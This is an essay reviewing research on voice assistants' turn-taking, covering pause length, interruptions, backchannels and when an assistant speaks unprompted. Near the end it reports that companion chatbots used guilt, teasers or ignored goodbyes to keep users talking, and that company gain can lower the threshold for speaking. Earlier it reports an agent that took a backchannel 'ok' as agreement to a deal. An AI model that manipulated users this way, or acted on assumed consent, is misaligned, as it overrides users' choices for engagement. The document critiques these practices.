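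An assistant can adapt to someone's pauses without copying them. People tend to match the length of each other's gaps in conversation, and Brandt and Hazel describe chatbots that imitate users who mix two languages. But a person who speaks slowly may still want a quick answer, and someone who stutters could reasonably take an assistant's matching hesitations as mockery. If an assistant relies only on a silence timer, allowing longer pauses delays every reply. A system that also predicts the end of a turn from the words could wait through a long pause mid-request and still answer promptly at the end.

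Copying a user's timing would also make that timing harder to learn. Cavalcanti and Skantze point out that the assistant is one of the two speakers whose timing it is trying to predict. If it slows down to match Marta and she slows down to match it, they may end up at a pace she would not have chosen.

### A setting the user controls

Users can also choose how long the assistant waits. Lea and colleagues suggested offering a small set of options, and Apple had by then introduced something similar. AppleVis' *How to Make Siri Wait Longer for You to Finish Speaking* (2022) describes the new Siri pause-time setting in iOS 16, released that September. The setting is still in iOS 27, and Apple's *Change Siri volume and speaking rate* lists the options as Default, Longer and Longest. iPhone Life's *How to Change Siri Voice Response Time* gives the waits as roughly two, three and four seconds, though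 these are not Apple's figures.

A setting for how long the assistant waits works from the first request, requires no guesses about accent or nationality, and won't shorten the wait because the user was in a hurry one morning. Its main weakness is that people have to know about it. Apple puts it in the Accessibility menu, where someone who pauses because she is speaking her third language may never think to look. The longer wait also applies when she only wants to know the time.

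Some phones let users hold down a button while they speak, so the assistant doesn't have to detect when they have finished. Of the 61 people in Lea and colleagues' survey, 27 had a device with this feature. All of them found it useful, and 14 called it "extremely useful". One wrote, "I don't feel rushed to finish what I need to say." But holding a button requires a free hand, and it doesn't work for a smart speaker across the room.

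Full-duplex models make a wait setting harder to provide. GPT-Live, for example, has no timer for a slider to adjust, so users have to ask in words, such as by telling it to keep quiet and listen. Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to* describes asking it to "slow down" as a remedy for a voice that talks too fast, but a slower voice can still start speaking too soon. Developers who build on the model can also describe the pace and style they want in its standing instructions, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API*.

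*Prompt-Guided Turn-Taking Prediction* (2025) offers a compromise for systems that still have a separate turn-taking predictor. It lets a voice activity projection model adjust its forecasts to written instructions such as "faster" or "calmer". A user could ask for more patience without knowing how long a pause she needs.

A user's request about timing, in any form, should take priority over anything the assistant has learned. If Marta's mother chooses the longest wait because she hates being cut off, the assistant should not shorten it just because she has spoken briskly for a week.

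## When should an assistant interrupt, and when should it yield?

An assistant should stop talking when the user tries to say something, but keep talking when she only murmurs "mhm". It should rarely interrupt her unless she has asked it to or is about to do something dangerous. These rules are hard to follow because the assistant often has to react before it can tell what kind of sound it is hearing. People have the same problem and usually solve it in under a second.

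### How people resolve overlap

Schegloff (2000), in *Overlapping talk and the organization of turn-taking for conversation*, describes what happens when two people talk at once. He first sets aside four kinds of overlap that seldom cause trouble:

- Someone starts just as the speaker is finishing, so the overlap soon ends by itself.
- A listener produces a backchannel such as "mhm".
- The speaker lets somebody into her turn to help her, for instance by supplying a name she can't remember.
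- People laugh, say goodbye or offer congratulations together, because it would be odd to do so one at a time.

In the remaining cases, two people want the same turn. Either may talk louder, raise their pitch, change speed, stretch a sound, or break off and repeat a word. Some of this sounds like stumbling but serves a purpose. In one recording, a woman talking over her friend draws out the first sound of "city" until the friend finishes her sentence. Then she says the whole phrase again without overlap.

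When two people talk at once, they settle who continues beat by beat, a beat being roughly a syllable. On the first beat, each person notices the other talking, and one of them may stop at once. If neither does, one often gets louder on the second beat, and the other has to give way or get louder too. Schegloff finds that the vast majority of overlaps are over by the third beat, which is about 0.6 seconds at the speed of Xia's German speakers. People who give way stop before the end of their sentence, which shows that they stop because of the other person.

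An assistant can copy this quick withdrawal, but it has little reason to compete for the turn to speak. Getting louder is risky even between people. Schegloff notes that speakers who raise their voices to compete tend to quieten down as soon as the other person stops, since they might otherwise sound angry or drunk.

An assistant should yield quickly only if the user wants the floor, but *TurnBench* found that a barge-in and a backchannel sound alike at first.

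### Four kinds of voice an assistant may hear

Suppose that Marta's assistant is explaining how long to rest the dough when its microphone picks up a voice. It could be any of these:

| What it hears | Fitting response | Cost of getting it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A barge-in: "No, wait, I meant the rye" | Stop and answer | It talks over her and may act on the wrong request |
| A backchannel: "Mhm" | Continue | It breaks off for nothing, or takes the sound as consent |
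| Talk to someone else: "Put that down, it's hot" | Pause, then resume | It replies to a remark meant for her son, or she misses part of the answer |
| Background speech: a newsreader on the radio | Continue | It stops for nobody, or obeys an instruction that nobody gave |

In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) tested how three voice agents handle interruptions and backchannels. The team works at a freight company and wanted an agent that could negotiate rates with truckers by phone. Two agents used a separate turn detector and ran on the software frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit, with default settings. The third was GPT-Live. A program played a trucker's recorded lines. Once the agent had been speaking for a second, the program played an interruption (such as a question about tolls),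 a backchannel, or nothing.

| | Pipecat | LiveKit | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped for an interruption | 26 of 27 | 22 of 22 | 25 of 26 |
| Median time to stop | 0.34 s | 0.88 s | 1.24 s |
| Stopped for a backchannel | 26 of 28 | 21 of 22 | 20 of 29 |
| Stopped when nobody spoke | 0 of 28 | 0 of 22 | 13 of 29 |

Pipecat and LiveKit treated nearly every "mhm" as an interruption. GPT-Live looks better, but its result is hard to interpret because it often paused for about a second in the middle of an answer when nobody had spoken (last row), so some of its 20 stops were probably coincidences. The difference between its stops for backchannels and for silence was not statistically significant.

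An agent's behaviour after stopping may matter more than whether it stops. GPT-Live resumed its sentence in 10 of 19 cases, compared with 5 of 26 for Pipecat and 5 of 21 for LiveKit. In another 10 cases, Pipecat responded as though the backchannel were an answer. In one call, the trucker asked for 18,000 pesos. The agent began to say that it could raise its offer, and had reached "sixteen" when the program played an "ok". The agent stopped, recorded an agreement at 16,500 pesos and hung up.

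This happened because the conversation log contained the agent's whole message, including a closing question about whether they had a deal, although the agent had spoken only the beginning aloud. The "ok" came next in the log, where it looked like a yes to that question. Pipecat registered a deal after such an "ok" in 3 of its 15 calls, LiveKit in 2 of 15 and GPT-Live in none. These counts are small, and all the recordings are of one speaker, but the fault is easy to understand and partly avoidable. The log should contain only the words the user has heard, and an "ok" spoken before the question should never authorise a payment or a contract.

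The assistant should pause when the user talks to someone else. Marta, for example, can't follow it while she is dealing with her son. When she has finished, it should go back to the start of the sentence she missed. Background speech is harder to handle. Ignoring every unfamiliar voice would keep the assistant from responding to the radio, but it would also make it ignore a visitor with a question.

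If the assistant can't tell whether the user wants to speak or is only acknowledging what it said, a short pause is often the best response. It lets the user speak if they want to, and if they only said "mhm", it delays them by about a second, provided that the assistant resumes from the same word. But pausing after every "mhm" becomes a nuisance.

### How people cope when every sound counts

Rudaz and colleagues show what this nuisance is like for users. They collected 100 recordings of museum visitors interacting with a robot called Pepper and 11 of people at home using ChatGPT's earlier Advanced Voice Mode, then analysed three excerpts in detail.

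In one case, a woman referred to as Emma, who can't read print because of an eye disease, asks the assistant to read her the newspaper. When it agrees to read or finishes a sentence, she says "oui", "d'accord" or "voilà", as people do to show that they are listening. Each time, the assistant starts its next sentence, breaks off after a few words, and begins again, often with a remark such as "exactly!" This happens five times. The only one it doesn't detect is a whispered "oui". After the fifth break, Emma clicks her tongue and twists her mouth, as though she had made a slip, and she makes no more of these sounds in the remaining minutes.

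The reading then went smoothly because Emma had stopped behaving like a listener. A developer counting false stops in the rest of her session would find none and might conclude that the detector worked well.

In the second excerpt, three people are playing cards, and one of them, Cédric, is learning the game from the assistant. When he asks it how many cards each player gets, his friend Guillaume silently holds up three fingers and mouths "trois". The assistant says ten. Guillaume shakes his head, and the third player questions the number under his breath. Cédric then tells the assistant that they want to play with three, and it replies that this is perfect. Since only sound would make the assistant respond, the players did not hide their gestures from the phone's camera.

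Rudaz and colleagues call these exchanges "aside sequences". When one card player explains a rule to a beginner, the others can usually hear and know they needn't answer. But the players here had to keep the assistant from hearing them at all, because it would have treated anything it heard as addressed to it.

At the museum, a visitor leaned towards Pepper and spoke up to address it, then turned away and spoke softly to his companion. An assistant could use loudness as a clue to whom someone is talking to. Gaze may also help. Rudaz and colleagues cite an experiment with a robot that took account of where people were looking and gave them time to talk to each other. People found it more cooperative than a version that relied on speech alone.

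Three excerpts can't show how common these habits are, and the recordings predate GPT-Live. But they do show people making an effort to prevent wrong responses, and a count of those responses would miss that effort.

### When the assistant does the interrupting

An interruption is easiest to justify when the user has requested it. If Marta is practising Italian and says "correct my pronunciation as I speak", she is letting the assistant into her turn on the condition that it helps her, as in the third of Schegloff's harmless overlaps. The assistant should say the word correctly and immediately let her continue. Her permission doesn't cover comments on her opinions, and it ends when the practice does. A speaker can also invite help without formally asking for it, by saying "put it in the, what's it called, the…" and waiting for someone to supply the word.

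An interruption can also be right if the user is about to act on a dangerous mistake. Suppose Marta says, "I'll just pour some bleach in with the vinegar, and then". The mixture gives off chlorine gas, so the assistant shouldn't wait to hear about the rest of her afternoon. Let *p* be the probability that waiting for the end of her turn would lead to harm, *H* the size of that harm, and *A* the cost of interrupting her for nothing. Interrupting is worthwhile if

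*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *A*

If the harm is 99 times as bad as a needless interruption, the assistant should break in whenever *p* is above 1%. If Marta is only planning to clean the sink tomorrow, *p* is close to zero and the assistant can wait for her to finish.

If the assistant spoke up at a probability just above 1%, nearly 99 of every 100 warnings would be needless, and Marta would probably stop listening to them. Each false alarm makes the next real warning less useful, so the threshold has to be higher than this calculation for a single warning suggests. The warning should start with the important words ("Stop, don't mix those") instead of an apology for interrupting. There seems to be little direct evidence on how people react to this kind of interruption, so the argument for it depends mainly on the size of the harm.

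If the user is merely wrong, waiting usually does little harm. Say Marta tells her mother that the bakery shuts at six, when it shuts at five. *Jarvis* (2026) notes that people prefer speakers to correct their own mistakes, and Marta may do so if the assistant gives her a moment. The paper describes an agent for group conversations that speaks up when the group lacks a fact or gets one wrong. Limiting it to facts it can check is sensible, but even a confirmed error doesn't have to be corrected mid-sentence. The assistant can give the right closing time when Marta has finished speaking, and the correction will still be useful if she hasn't left for the bakery.

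Long-windedness is an even weaker reason to interrupt. People cut a rambling speaker short partly because they have other things to do, but a kitchen assistant does not. An assistant on an emergency line has more reason to interrupt, because the caller needs help quickly and other callers may be waiting.

### When a safety system breaks in

Some interruptions come from a separate system that supervises the conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes automated checks on both what the user says and what the model generates during the conversation. If they detect something potentially unsafe, the system can steer the model's answer or break it off, play a spoken safety message, or show support resources as text. In higher-risk cases, it can end the call. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time*, these measures can take effect while the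 user is still speaking.

These measures interrupt the user to very different degrees. Text on the screen doesn't interrupt her at all. Cutting off the assistant's answer leaves her free to talk. A spoken message that starts during her turn interrupts her, and ending the call stops both her and the assistant from continuing.

The developer has a reason to act this fast when the assistant is speaking. A text assistant can hold back a paragraph until a filter has checked it, but a voice assistant would be too slow for conversation if it waited for the filter to check the complete answer. It therefore starts speaking before the check is finished, and the user may have heard half the answer by the time the filter finds a problem.

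False alarms can do harm here. Someone who has just managed to say they are thinking of suicide could take a recorded message or a dead line as a refusal to listen, while a novelist talking through a poisoning scene would only be annoyed. The system card reports tests of how safely the models answer difficult prompts, but not how often the safety system interrupts by mistake or how callers react. It would help if the assistant explained why it had stopped, since a sudden silence sounds the same as a lost connection.

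Unlike a pronunciation correction, a safety interruption doesn't depend on the user's permission. It is also a norm choice, not a timing fault.

### How people judge early and late starts

In an early experiment, ter Maat, Truong and Heylen (2010, *How turn-taking strategies influence users' impressions of an agent*) had people talk to an artificial interviewer secretly controlled by a person, who followed a particular strategy for when to start speaking. Participants then rated the interviewer's personality, emotions, social skills and interviewing on 27 scales, each running between two opposite descriptions. Changing the strategy changed how agreeable, assertive and skilled at conversation the interviewer seemed, and how much rapport people felt with it.

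A fuller account, *How Agents' Turn-taking Strategies Influence Impressions and Response Behaviors* (2011), adds a study in which people listened to computer-generated conversations between two speakers whose words were unintelligible, so listeners couldn't judge them by what they said. Across the two studies, an agent seemed less agreeable and more assertive when it started too early, and the reverse when it left pauses between turns. Pauses also gave people a greater feeling of rapport. The agent's timing also changed how the participants spoke.

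These results appear to conflict with Templeton and colleagues' finding that people feel more connected when replies come quickly. The setting may explain the difference. A pause in an interview gives the person answering time to add more, whereas in a chat between equals it can suggest that the other person's attention has wandered. A reply can also be quick without cutting anybody off.

Later work reached similar conclusions about early starts. Saga and Pelachaud (2025), in *Voice Activity Projection Model with Multimodal Encoders*, cite studies from 2016 and 2023 that found interrupting agents seem less agreeable and more assertive, though Pelachaud was an author of both. *What If I Speak Now?* (Janowski and André, 2019) describes a model that chooses when a virtual character speaks based on how extraverted it is meant to be. In an online survey, viewers watched videos of two such characters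 talking to people, and their impressions of the characters' extraversion, agreeableness and status matched what the researchers had intended. A developer can therefore make an assistant seem dominant through its timing, perhaps without meaning to.

Rudaz and colleagues describe an experiment by Cumbal and colleagues in which an agent responded to people's interruptions by ignoring them, yielding at once, or acknowledging them. The agent's response affected the personality people attributed to it, how long they spoke and how easily they interrupted it.

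Most of these experiments measured impressions, so they don't show whether an interruption was useful. An assertive manner may also suit a driving instructor better than a counsellor.

### Should assistants avoid uninvited interruption by default?

The argument for yielding by default is that waiting too long usually does less harm than interrupting. An assistant that waits too long can say the same thing a few seconds later, but a user who is cut off may forget what she was saying, and someone who stutters may struggle to restart the sentence. Today's assistants also interrupt people by accident. If they sometimes interrupt deliberately too, users can't tell whether an assistant has something important to say or has misread a pause, so they may learn to talk over its warnings.

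People differ in how they hear overlapping speech. Among speakers with Tannen's high-involvement style, a listener who waits silently for the end of every turn can seem bored, so requiring assistants to do the same would impose one group's manners on everybody. *RESPOND* reports that people find agents that support both interruptions and backchannels more natural, fluent and engaging than agents that keep to strict turns.

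This is a good objection to silence but a weaker one to the default, because an assistant can speak while the user is talking without trying to take the floor. It can say "oh no" during a story about a burnt loaf, laugh along, or supply a missing word. The research that *RESPOND* cites doesn't establish how much further an assistant should go, because people may like an agent that handles their interruptions well without wanting one that interrupts them.

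A better objection is that waiting can waste the user's effort. If Marta starts dictating a long recipe after the assistant has lost its connection, or is adding fifteen items to the wrong shopping list, she would much rather hear about it after five seconds than after three minutes. It would be polite for a person to interrupt in these cases, and the assistant's default should allow it too. The assistant can wait for the next possible completion point, which will seldom be far off, and keep the message to a few words.

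With that exception and the one for danger, the default seems right for an assistant that doesn't yet know its user. A user who enjoys livelier conversation can tell it to jump in. It can also learn from how she reacts when it makes a short remark during her turn. If she carries on talking, the remark was probably welcome or at least harmless. If she keeps stopping, she is treating its remarks as interruptions, and it should make fewer of them.

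## When should an assistant speak without being asked?

An assistant should speak unasked when the chance that the user will welcome the remark justifies the risk of disturbing her. A warning about a fire easily passes this test. Most other remarks can wait until she is less busy, and some are not worth making at all. Its decisions to speak are harder to trust when the company behind the assistant earns more the longer people talk to it.

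### Weighing a remark against silence

The usual starting point is a rule that *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed for LookOut, a Microsoft calendar assistant. LookOut read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It opened her calendar and filled in an appointment if the probability was high enough, and did nothing if the probability was low.

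Four outcomes are possible, because the user either wants help or doesn't, and the program either gives it or doesn't. Horvitz assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user, and has the program choose the option with the higher expected utility. For an assistant that speaks, the four numbers reduce to two. Let *B* be how much better a wanted remark is than silence, and *C* how much worse an unwanted remark is than silence. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the remark, the assistant should speak when

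*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

The calculation about Marta's bleach had the same form, with the harm avoided as the benefit. Suppose she is kneading and the assistant could remind her to heat the oven. If an unwanted reminder causes 6 units of annoyance and a wanted one brings 4 units of benefit, the threshold is 6 / (6 + 4) = 0.6. In a household where people find unasked speech twice as unpleasant, the annoyance is 12 and the threshold is 12 / (12 + 4) = 0.75. An assistant that is 70% sure the user wants the reminder should therefore speak in the first household and stay quiet in the second.

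The threshold for offering help also changes during the day. Horvitz notes that an unwanted offer does more damage when the user is deeply absorbed in something else, which raises the threshold. It falls when she is in a hurry, because going without help she wanted is worse.

If an assistant can wait and speak later, *B* should be the extra benefit of speaking now rather than at the next good moment. For a smoke alarm, this is enormous. For Marta's car insurance, which runs out on Friday, it is close to zero for most of the week, so the threshold is close to 1 and almost any better moment is worth waiting for. The assistant was wrong to announce it while she was busy with the dough, because it could have told her after she had washed her hands or sent a message to her phone.

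LookOut used a simple version of this idea. Horvitz found that people wanted more time to read a long email than a short one before they accepted help with it, so the program waited longer before offering help with longer messages. It could also learn how long to wait for a particular user by measuring how long she read before opening the calendar herself.

### Asking first

LookOut had a third option, which was to ask the user whether she wanted help. Asking is usually less annoying than unwanted help, but also less useful than help that arrives without a question. With invented numbers, the options might compare like this:

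| | She wants the help | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | +3 | −2 |
| Help at once | +4 | −6 |

The assistant should stay silent when *p* is below 0.4, ask whether to help when it is between 0.4 and 0.8, and help without asking when it is above 0.8.

Asking first works well on a screen, where the user can ignore a question, but a spoken question may disturb her almost as much as the remark itself. "Can I tell you something about the oven?" takes about as long to say as "The oven isn't on yet", and Marta has to answer it. If the penalty for an unwanted question is 5 instead of 2, asking is not the best choice at any probability.

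The evidence is mixed on whether an assistant should ask permission before speaking. *Proactive behavior in voice assistants* (Bérubé, Nißen et al., 2024) reviews 21 studies of assistants that speak first. In one, a smart speaker in people's homes began some conversations directly, some after a short sound, and some with "Hey, are you available?" People responded to 38% of the direct openings, 43% of those after the sound and 36% of those after the question, though they said they liked the question best. Only seven people took part, so the differences in response may be due to chance. In another study, people ordering food found an assistant's comments on their choices more appropriate when it didn't ask permission first.

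*Runtime permissions for privacy in proactive intelligent assistants* describes a similar problem with privacy. An assistant that makes suggestions during a conversation has to listen to all of it, but asking for permission along the way interrupts people. In the study, 23 pairs of people talked while an assistant, secretly operated by a person, offered suggestions and asked for permission in various ways. Most participants were excited about the device and wanted control over its actions and their data, but they generally cared more about not being interrupted than about controlling in detail what the device would hear. This is a good argument for asking about listening once, in the settings, instead of repeatedly during conversations.

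The way an assistant makes an offer can make it less disruptive. LookOut could appear as an animated character that spoke its question and listened for the answer. If the user ignored it, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. If the user said "hmm" or "uh", it stayed longer, because the user seemed to be considering the offer. People take similar care with each other. According to *Comparing Perceptions of Static and Adaptive Proactive Speech Agents* (2024), people who have to interrupt someone busy tend to keep it short and pick a good moment, and they sometimes open politely.

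### When people are free to talk

To use the rule, an assistant must estimate how much a remark would disturb the user and how likely she is to want it. Research on *interruptibility*, or how interruptible a person is at a given moment, mainly helps with the first estimate. Researchers interrupt people during ordinary life, ask whether it is a good moment, and look for signs that a machine could use to predict the answer.

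Cha, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Hello There! Is Now a Good Time to Talk?*, did this with a smart speaker. They put one in each of 20 shared student rooms in South Korea for a week. About every 20 minutes, or when a camera detected movement, the speaker asked, "Is now a good time to talk?" The 40 students answered yes or no and said what they were doing. Of 3,500 answers, 53% were "yes", but the share depended heavily on the activity:

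| Activity | Good time to talk |
|---|---|
| Just back from outside the building | 98% |
| Using the internet or a phone | 92% |
| Resting | 85% |
| Doing laundry or cleaning | 85% |
| Watching videos | 72% |
| Eating | 60% |
| Talking face to face | 40% |
| About to go out | 37% |
| Playing a video game | 36% |
| Working or studying | 21% |
| Getting ready to sleep | 11% |
| Sleeping | 4% |

(The speaker woke some of the sleepers, and three of the 76 answers in that row were nevertheless "yes".)

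Moments between activities were particularly good times to speak. When the speaker asked at random times, students who were working or studying said yes only 18% of the time. When it asked just as they were about to start, they said yes in 30 of 41 cases, or 73%. One student said she concentrated less at such moments. Students were also receptive when they came into the room, but not when they were leaving, because they were often in a hurry and would soon be out of earshot. An assistant with something to tell Marta could therefore wait until she comes home or puts the dough aside to rise.

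Students faced other obstacles besides being busy. One couldn't hear the speaker over a hair dryer, and another felt awkward talking while brushing his teeth. Students were almost as willing to talk when a roommate was present (50%) as when they were alone (55%), but some refused because they didn't want to disturb the other person. A roommate's presence would matter more for a reminder about money or health, because everyone in the room would hear it.

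These percentages apply only to useful remarks, because the researchers told the students to imagine that the speaker was offering a useful service. If a developer treated them as the probability that a remark is welcome, an assistant with a threshold of 0.6 would speak to students who were watching videos, and one with a threshold of 0.75 would not. But a real assistant can't assume that its remarks are useful. If only half of them are, even a student who is browsing on her phone will welcome only about 46% of them, and the assistant should stay quiet at either threshold.

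The results also may not apply outside a dormitory. Bérubé and colleagues describe a smaller study of 13 people in private homes, who were most open to interruption during entertainment and during work or study, whereas the Korean students found studying one of the worst times. The two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, or the studies may have measured willingness differently, but this evidence doesn't justify building in a fixed rule about work.

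Drivers are easier to study because the car already measures much of what they are doing. In another study in the review, a voice asked 62 drivers, "Is now a good time?" They said yes more often when the steering wheel was straight, the speed was steady or the car had stopped. They also said yes 81% of the time when on the right route, but 67% when they had gone off it. Other researchers later had people judge from the recordings whether each moment was safe for a conversation. Drivers often refused even when the observers thought it was safe, so an assistant that detected only danger would still speak too often.

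Estimating these things can also intrude on people's privacy. Cha and colleagues' speaker photographed the room every three seconds to detect movement. The researchers blurred the pictures and removed the colour, but a family might reasonably prefer a badly timed reminder to a camera in the bedroom.

### What people want from an assistant that speaks first

People's reactions to unprompted speech depend a great deal on how researchers ask. In *May I Interrupt?* (Reicherts and colleagues, 2021), people rated eight imagined scenes in which a smart speaker started a conversation. Their ratings were "surprisingly positive", although they worried about privacy, losing control, and the speaker interfering when they were with other people.

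Bérubé and colleagues describe a study in which 205 people wrote conversations with a perfect voice assistant. The assistant started only 8.1% of them, though the share rose to 27.3% in a scene where the user was playing loud music and had noise-sensitive neighbours. These dialogues suggest that few people miss having an assistant that speaks first. They are weak evidence that people would object to one, because writers who think of assistants as things that answer questions may not have considered the alternative.

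In a laboratory mock-up of a smart home, 41 people tried two versions of an assistant. One was outgoing and cheerful, while the other was calmer and took the initiative less often. The calmer version was preferred by 61%. Some people found the outgoing one "patronizing", and it also reminded them of a "stranger living in their home". Because the versions also differed in personality, it isn't clear how much of the dislike was due to unasked speech.

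Assistants can also get in the way of conversations between people. Researchers gave pairs of strangers in a coffee room smartphones that asked them questions, hoping to get them talking to each other. The strangers did talk, but mostly to the assistants. They let the assistants run the conversation in 12 of 18 sessions, and they talked much beyond answering the questions in only seven of the 18.

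Bérubé and colleagues conclude that speaking first has a clear benefit only in emergencies and where safety is at stake, with mixed results elsewhere. This is plausible, because the threshold for speaking is lower when the benefit is large, but the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. When people ranked storyboards of a home assistant, they rated an emergency as the most useful and appropriate time for it to speak, and found it most intrusive when it intervened in an argument. But the emergencies were hypothetical, and almost anyone would approve of a fire warning in a storyboard.

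The review also counts an experiment on a Chinese payments platform, where an assistant talked to customers about payments that looked fraudulent. Customers cancelled 29.6% of the payments when the assistant was proactive and 27.3% when it followed fixed rules. The difference was statistically significant but small, and trust in the two assistants did not differ significantly. (Cancelling isn't always right either, since some of the payments may have been honest.)

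In an emergency, an assistant should give any warning it can but save unrelated remarks until the emergency has passed. In a simulated ride in a self-driving car, people did not mind an assistant bringing up unrelated subjects in most traffic, but they did mind when an emergency vehicle was approaching.

Very few studies compare how people in different countries react to help they didn't ask for. One of them, a 2018 survey summarised by Bérubé and colleagues, asked 1,550 people in the United States and Germany about three scenes in a car, in which the assistant could suggest a parking space, remind the driver of a meeting or offer to save an address. Both groups generally preferred an assistant that made suggestions to one that only notified them or said nothing. The Americans liked suggestions slightly more and were more positive about assistants that use personal data to adapt to them.

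That difference may have as much to do with privacy as with speech, and answers about parking don't predict how a family in either country would feel about reminders at dinner. The Korean students' answers also can't be compared with the American drivers', because the researchers asked them about different activities. The household in the earlier example, where unasked speech did twice as much harm, could be Apache or German, or it could be Marta's when she is having a bad day. No study in the review measures how that harm varies by culture, so a developer would do better to have the assistant speak little at first in every culture and learn from the particular user.

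### Finding something worth saying

An assistant also needs to judge whether its remark is worth hearing. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied this in group chats, where anyone may speak next. Language models were bad at predicting who would. OpenAI's GPT-4o named the next speaker correctly 70% of the time when a message was addressed to a particular person, but only 12% of the time, about the same as guessing, when it was open to everyone. Who responds to an open message depends on what each person has to say, which the others can't see.

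Liu and colleagues therefore asked people what they had been thinking. In groups of three, 24 participants held four ten-minute text chats on subjects such as planning a trip. They then went through each chat message by message and explained when they had wanted to say something and why they had or hadn't. Participants most often mentioned whether the thought was relevant to them and the conversation (77 mentions, compared with 14 for urgency). They also mentioned filling a gap in what people knew, leaving room for others, keeping to the thread and not repeating a point.

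The researchers then built a chatbot that imitates this process:

- A new message, or ten seconds without one, prompts the chatbot to look up related items in its memory.
- A language model writes several short candidate remarks, which the researchers call thoughts.
- For each candidate, the model gives two reasons to say it and two reasons not to, then rates it from 1 to 5.
- If the floor is open, the chatbot posts its best candidate when the rating is above a set threshold. It uses a separate threshold for breaking in when somebody else has been asked to reply.

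Asking the model for reasons against each remark made it less likely to overrate its own ideas. This seems a useful precaution for any assistant that decides whether to speak, because a model that has just written a remark can usually find a reason to say it.

Participants preferred this chatbot more than 82% of the time to one that predicted the next speaker. *Interacting with Thoughtful AI* (2025), which presents this project and several others, says that existing agents tend either to wait for a request or interrupt too often. But the comparison was with a poor chatbot that also joined in unasked, so the result does not show that people prefer an agent that joins in to one that waits. The result also comes from typed chat, where several people can post at once without interrupting each other.

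The chatbot multiplies its ratings by 1.02 for every step of the conversation in which it stays silent, on the theory that people who have been quiet for a long time want to make their presence felt. After 35 silent steps, a remark that first scored 2 would score 4. This would be a mistake in a kitchen assistant, which doesn't need to maintain its presence the way a guest at a party may feel pressure to. If it has had nothing useful to tell Marta all afternoon, it should apply the same standard in the evening.

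An earlier project, *Proactive Agent* (2024), trained a model to make this judgement from people's reactions. Yaxi Lu and colleagues recorded what people did on their computers, had a model suggest tasks it could take over, and asked human judges which offers they would accept. They then trained a second model to imitate the judges and used its ratings to help train the agent. The best version scored about 66% on a measure that penalises both unwanted offers and missed chances to help, which was better than the general-purpose models of the time, which mostly offered help too often. However, the judges were deciding whether an offer made sense, and someone busy with their own work might refuse a sensible offer.

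Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, measured whether unasked help improved people's work. Sixty-five students did programming tasks in an online editor, each spending 20 minutes with an ordinary chatbot and 20 minutes with one of three versions that also made suggestions unasked. Two versions waited until the student had been idle for five seconds and left at least 20 seconds between sets of suggestions. One of these could also preview its changes in the student's code. The third waited only five seconds between sets and showed up to five suggestions at a time instead of three. The assistants offered help immediately after an error.

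| Version | Increase in tests passed | Students who preferred it to the ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 18.0% | 90% |
| Suggestions with preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| Frequent suggestions | 11.6% | 47% |

The frequent suggestions improved the students' work about as much as the suggestions with preview, but only about half of the students wanted them, and several called them distracting or annoying. Students who got the frequent suggestions opened more per task than students with the less frequent version (9.5 against 6.4) but copied fewer into their code (2.1 against 3.1). These differences were not statistically significant, but they fit the complaints. A company that counted only opened suggestions would have wrongly concluded that students liked the frequent version best.

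The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of speaking first. The proactive versions could read the student's code, while the ordinary chatbot could see only what the student pasted in. Some students said they liked the proactive version because it knew what they were working on. A fairer test would give the ordinary chatbot the code too and vary only who speaks first. The frequent version also had less detailed instructions, so its unpopularity may not be entirely due to timing.

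A spoken suggestion is also more intrusive than a written one. Chen and colleagues' assistants first showed a single line, which a student could glance at and ignore. Nobody can skim a spoken sentence, and Marta can't finish listening to her son while the assistant describes a better way to knead. If an extra written suggestion every few seconds put off half the students, a voice assistant should speak far less often. Students in every group asked to be able to turn the suggestions off or change how often they came, and a voice assistant should offer the same control.

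### When the company gains from the conversation

Horvitz's rule counts only what is good for the user. A company may also gain when its assistant starts a conversation, because the user might buy something, see an advertisement or keep paying for a subscription. Suppose this is worth 3 on the same scale as before, whether or not the user wanted to talk. With a cost of 6 and a benefit of 4, an assistant that added the company's gain to the user's would speak whenever

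4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) + 3 > 0

which is true for any *p* above 0.3. The threshold has fallen by half, although nothing has changed for the user. At *p* = 0.4, she would not want six out of ten of the remarks.

The conflict is easy to see in the services that companies propose. When Cha and colleagues explained to students what a proactive speaker might do, they gave three examples based on popular Amazon Echo services. The speaker could notice that they were running out of toilet paper and order more, tell them about a sale, or announce a new film and book tickets. All three end in a purchase, so although a student might be glad of the toilet paper, the speaker's owner and its maker have different reasons for wanting it to mention it.

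The company's interest can also shape the assistant through the measure used to improve it, even if nobody decides to put profit first. Developers can easily count how often people reply, but it is harder to find out whether they were glad to be asked. Bérubé and colleagues describe a live test in which an assistant added unrequested information to conversations about basketball. It got more follow-up questions and more explicit praise than Google Assistant, but explicit complaints rose by more than praise did. An assistant trained on follow-up questions alone would have learned to add more information, and the complaints would not have affected its training.

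Ending a conversation is a particularly clear case, because the user has said what she wants. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined replies to 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or partners. About four in ten replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user there. Some chatbots made the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at something interesting she would miss, and some ignored her goodbye.

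In experiments with 3,300 American adults, when a chatbot used these tactics in response to a goodbye, some produced up to 14 times as much engagement afterwards as a neutral reply. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made them feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, so they may hurt the business in the long run. But a developer who tests a new version for a week will see the longer conversations and probably miss the people who leave the following month.

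These conversations were typed, and a voice could make such a reply harder to ignore. Hanging up on a voice that sounds hurt feels rude, even when the user knows it is a machine. Most people would consider a pleading tone manipulative even from a friend, whose feelings a sudden departure could hurt.

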